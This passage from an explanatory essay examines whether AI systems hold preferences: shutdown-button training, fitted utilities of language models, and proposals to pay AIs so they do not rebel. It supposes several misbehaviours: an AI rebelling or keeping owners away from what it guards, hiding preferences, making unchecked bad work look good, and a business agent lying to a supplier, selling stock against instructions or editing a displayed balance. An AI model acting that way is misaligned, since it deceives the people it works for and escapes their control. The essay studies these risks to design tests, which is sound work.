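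The button also creates a training problem. An AI can learn from experience what counts as a press only if somebody presses buttons during training, but a single press of the real one would make its goal impossible to achieve, so the trainers would have to use imitations. If the AI avoided pressing any of them, it might still not have learned a goal about one particular button in a bunker. It might have learned to protect buttons in general, to avoid the penalty that followed a press, or to do whatever the trainers seemed to want.

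The person who suggested the tungsten cube also had doubts about instilling a desire for it. AIs will probably come to crave reward anyway, since reward shapes them, and strengthening that craving should be easier than adding a new one for tungsten. They guessed that this objection was decisive, but wanted a clearer idea of what would go wrong.

In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can reliably train any particular temperament into an AI. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that training an AI not to try too hard would produce only a superficial patch that wouldn't last once the AI was capable enough to cure cancer. They think "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They describe their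 argument about adding up preferences as a simplification of this deeper reason, so refuting that argument wouldn't change their minds.

*Can we just make it lazy?* gives the example of a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working servant. Similarly, a machine that does just enough to finish its job may find that the easiest way is to build a more energetic machine. This is a problem for machines that accept the first adequate plan, but less so for one that maximises a bounded utility function, because it would compare the servant with its other options and might reject it as too risky. But a machine whose goal was to keep its cube safe would have reason to build a servant that guarded the cube more fiercely, if it expected the servant to share that goal.

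*Risk-Averse AIs* offers a more hopeful view of training caution than its critics do of training laziness. Trainers can calculate exactly which of two gambles a cautious AI should choose, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong answer. They also don't need to instill an exact level of caution. If the 0.01 in the utility function were 0.000001, the payment needed to prevent the rebellion would rise from $394 to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a very capable AI. In initial experiments the paper mentions, language models that learned caution with small sums remained substantially, though imperfectly, cautious when the stakes were astronomically high. But the models were choosing between gambles, and none had a real opportunity to take over the world.

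A trainer could try something similar with the cube, for example by truthfully offering to leave it on the desk for an extra week if the AI does some dull work. If the AI accepted, that would be weak evidence that it wanted the cube, because it might only have learned that trainers approve of accepting. A better test would offer the AI a choice between a higher score and keeping the cube there longer, in a case where the AI would never learn whether the cube had stayed. Even an AI that always chose the cube might treat the desk very differently once it could keep its owners out of the room.

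## What do present AI systems do when money or goods are at stake?

Researchers can ask a language model whether it would rather receive $10 or a kayak, even though it has no way to keep either. If its answers are consistent enough, they can write down a utility function that predicts them. Showing that the model wants the kayak is harder, because it may be giving the answer most people would give, or the one it has learned to expect from a helpful assistant.

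### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes. Some concerned the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. Others concerned the model itself, such as receiving $10, $500,000, a kayak or a horse, or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. The researchers showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter. They asked each question ten times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

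They then gave every outcome o an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), which allows for some randomness in the model's choices. The predicted chance that it chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. If a model chooses a kayak over a coffee mug 84% of the time, the kayak's utility must be 1 higher than the mug's. If it also chooses $5,000 over the kayak 84% of the time, $5,000 is 2 above the mug, and the model should choose it over the mug about 98% of the time. We can check that prediction by asking.

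Mazeika and colleagues made many such checks, fitting the utilities to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs and then testing them on other pairs. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the utilities predicted which outcome it would favour 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Larger models were generally more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle like Maurice's.

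Larger models also followed expected utility theory more closely when comparing gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The formula measures the gap between two outcomes relative to the noise in the model's choices, so it doesn't measure how much the model cares. A person might always choose $101 over $100 but care too little about the extra dollar to cross the road for it.

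### Ten lives for one, and a car for $3,000

The best-known results of the study are its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers that give equal utility. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, one life in the second is worth ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Models deny ranking lives this way when somebody asks them directly.

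GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten lives for one comes from comparing two fitted curves, not from offering it that trade and seeing it accept. Because the curves are logarithmic, small errors in the fit can change the rate substantially. If the difference in b between the curves were 1.8 or 2.8 instead of 2.3, the rate would be about 6 or 16.

These exchange rates concern lives and years of well-being, not money. The study used money to test patience, offering a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fit a *hyperbolic* discount curve, on which the value of a delayed sum falls quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose $1,000 in ten months is worth $500 now. On a simple hyperbolic curve, $1,000 in 60 months would then be worth about $143, compared with about $16 if the value fell by the same proportion every month.

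GPT-4o discounts future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. It couldn't have spent the $1,000 on either date, but it learned to write from text by people who could. Answering as a person would is enough to produce a hyperbolic curve, whether or not the model has any use for money. The curve therefore doesn't by itself establish Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that these models place considerable weight on the future.

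In a second example, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. When the sum was raised to $10,000 or lowered to $1,000, it chose by the content of the options instead. Mazeika and colleagues think that models express indifference in forced choices by always picking the same letter. As evidence, they report that utilities predict choices better across many models when the results from both orders are averaged, which turns "always A" into a tie. If they are right, a car is worth about $3,000 to GPT-4o, at least when it answers this question.

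### What happens when the question changes

Critics first object that the models had to choose. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries but let the model say it was indifferent, the ranking no longer appeared. They also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

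Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's preferences depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the option labels from A and B to Red and Blue, and put the questions after long passages of software code. The utilities fitted to the model's answers stayed highly correlated across these changes. But none of the changes let the model decline to choose. A model that slightly favours one of two countries when it has to choose may call them equal when it is allowed to, and averaging its answers over both orders of the options won't remove that slight preference.

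Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the outcomes instead of the question. If a model prefers $3,000 to a bicycle, it should also prefer $4,000 to the bicycle. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, created seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. For each pairing of an original outcome with a comparison outcome, a model passed only if improving the first never made the model less likely to choose it.

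| Model | Passes when answering at once | Passes when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply grow with capability.

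The paper acknowledges that its test is strict, because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 14% chance of a dip, only about 40% of the sequences would pass. A pass rate of 41.3% can therefore be consistent with utilities that predict about nine in ten choices. The ladders also depend on AI models' opinions, since one model wrote them and another checked that each step was an improvement, although people reviewed them too. Even so, it would be hard to trade with an agent that sometimes accepted $3,000 for a bicycle but refused $4,000.

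Inconsistent answers could also come from several consistent preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asks whether one model's repeated choices combine more than one ranking. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- car, cash, kayak
- cash, kayak, car
- kayak, car, cash

It will choose the car over cash, cash over the kayak, and the kayak over the car, each two times in three. These choices form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent. If models are like this, what a model prefers may depend on which ranking, or which character, the conversation has brought out.

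Prices allow a more exact test. If a person's utility is the value of her goods plus the dollars she has, and she values a kayak at $500 and a bicycle at $300, she should need $200 in compensation to accept the bicycle in place of the kayak. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that models' estimates don't add up in this way when a model judges on behalf of a person who has described her preferences. Since the models were estimating another person's preferences, this isn't direct evidence about the models' own preferences. But it is a reason not to rely on a model to shop for you using a single fixed price for each thing you care about.

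### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

If a person says she would love a trip to Rome, we expect her to make some effort to win one. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for the same connection between preference and effort in seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among religions, animals, countries and political policies, mostly in the form of lives saved. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, so the models had coherent preferences by the earlier standard.

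The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the task once for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and once for an outcome near the bottom. Three AI judges, who didn't know what the sponsor had promised, picked the better piece of work. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the instructions to check that the models could do better or worse.

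| First version of the instructions | Second version | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor funds something the model ranks high | The sponsor funds something it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Stresses how much good work matters | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| The sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The 51.2% in the first row, based on 8,400 comparisons, is indistinguishable from chance. The promised outcome had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but 25 of them improved when the instructions stressed good work. Letting the models reason about the essay task made no difference, and they did no better work for the chance to save 1,000 human lives than with nothing at stake.

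The exhortation improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. It is harder to rule out that they may not have believed the sponsor's promise. They wrote worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, so the promise had some effect. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and models may do so even when they don't believe the project is real.

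The rewards were lives and policies, so the experiment doesn't show that money would fail too. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research on promising a model a tip for a correct answer. If a tip improved the answer, that wouldn't show that the model wanted the money, because the model could have learned from people's writing that those who offer tips usually want careful work. To test which explanation is right, we would have to promise a reward every time and change only what the reward was. Zhou and Ackerman did this with lives and policies, and the effect disappeared.

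This also matters for anyone who wants to train a new desire into an AI. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated panel of citizens, and its agreement with the panel rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A developer could probably train a model to choose the tungsten cube in the same way, but given Zhou and Ackerman's results, we shouldn't assume that the model would then act to keep the cube on the desk.

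### Fifty dollars and the Stamp Act

Redwood Research proposes satisfying AIs' unintended preferences when they are cheap to satisfy. This requires AIs that act for the sake of a payment, because a payment can't restrain an AI that doesn't. The proposal compares such preferences to hunger. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls all the food, but is less inclined to help if it has found a spilled bag of food. Similarly, an AI whose work developers can't check may be able to get what it wants by making bad work look good.

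To find out how much to pay, the developers fix a neutral outcome for an AI that they catch misbehaving. They then look for a payment S that leaves the AI indifferent between a sure S and, say, a 99% chance of whatever affordable thing it wants most:

U(S) = 0.99 × U(best) + 0.01 × U(neutral)

Suppose the AI's utility from a donation of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.1w), the best outcome on offer is a $100 donation, and the neutral outcome is no donation. Then S is about $46. An AI that valued every dollar equally would need $99, so the method is much cheaper when the AI's preference is satiable. As with Bostrom's tokens, the AI must also believe that the developers will pay.

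The payment could also be a score. Developers could calculate the change that a perfect score would make to the AI's parameters and then never use the changed version. That should satisfy an AI that wants the score for its own sake, but not one that wants the score because it would influence later models.

The proposal's author tried a rough version of it on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, after giving the model a draft to read. The task was to explain why the Stamp Act mattered to the American Revolution. Claude could choose either a $50 donation to a charity it picked, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It was free to do the task either way.

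In one sample Claude chose the donation and named the Against Malaria Foundation. It denied having a lasting desire for money or praise, and said the donation seemed right in this conversation. The author admits setting up the options badly, because the alternative was also limited to $50 and Claude could never win more than the sure donation. In the other sample, with the limit raised to $60, Claude explained the Stamp Act but declined both options, saying that choosing a charity would only be imitating what a helpful AI would say.

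Neither answer is much evidence about whether Claude wants money. Choosing a donation doesn't show that it wants to have anything, and a model that has just read an essay about AIs' hidden desires may be responding to the essay. A refusal could be honest, or Claude could be saying what it was trained to say about itself. A summary of its reasoning in the second sample includes a denial that it secretly wants "a number to go up", which the author thought might mean that Claude regarded such a desire as unwelcome. The author reports giving the $55 to GiveDirectly, a different charity from the one in the published transcript, so a model that cared which charity received the money would have had some reason to doubt the next offer.

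The author thinks the biggest obstacle is probably finding out what an AI wants. An AI might hide a preference because it expects disapproval or doesn't believe that anyone will pay. Some preferences also can't be tested honestly with repeated offers. For example, if an AI wants its developers to store it permanently, they will either do so or not, so they can't truthfully offer a different answer with every task. An AI may also treat a lottery written into its instructions differently from its own uncertainty about whether a rebellion would work. If it is overconfident about rebelling, the measured S will be too low.

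Paying the AI could also make it less useful. It might give up sooner on a program that keeps failing its tests, because it no longer needs a high score. More training might restore its effort, but could also teach it to be dissatisfied with the payment. The most serious risk is that once its easily satisfied preferences are met, the AI may act on more ambitious ones. To rule this out, developers would have to show that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences are easily satisfied, which is much harder than finding a few that are.

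### Telling an agent to make money

An agent that runs a business seems to offer better evidence than a questionnaire, because it has to act. For example, a shop's owner might tell an AI agent to maximize the shop's bank balance within a year. The agent might then haggle with suppliers, raise prices before a holiday, and save $200 by telling a supplier about a rival offer that doesn't exist.

An agent might lie to the supplier because it wanted money, because it took its instructions too literally, or because it was playing a ruthless trader. Zhou and Ackerman found that instructions and roles changed how well their models worked but preferred outcomes didn't, which makes the last two explanations more plausible than they might seem. A high balance at the end of the year would mostly show that the agent was good at business.

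We could learn more by changing the instruction while leaving the agent able to make money. Suppose the owner decides to close the shop and tells the agent to give the remaining stock to a school. An agent that follows instructions should do so. If it secretly sold the stock instead, its behavior would be harder to explain as obedience, though it might still be playing the role of a trader. To test that, we could start a new conversation that doesn't mention trading and see whether the agent neglects its other tasks to get money.

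The owner could also test what the agent treats as money. She could let it edit the balance on her screen without changing the account at the bank. An agent that raised the displayed figure would be pursuing that figure. If it left the screen alone but accepted payment in a currency that no shop would take, as long as the bank recorded it at face value, it would care about the account but not about what the money could buy.
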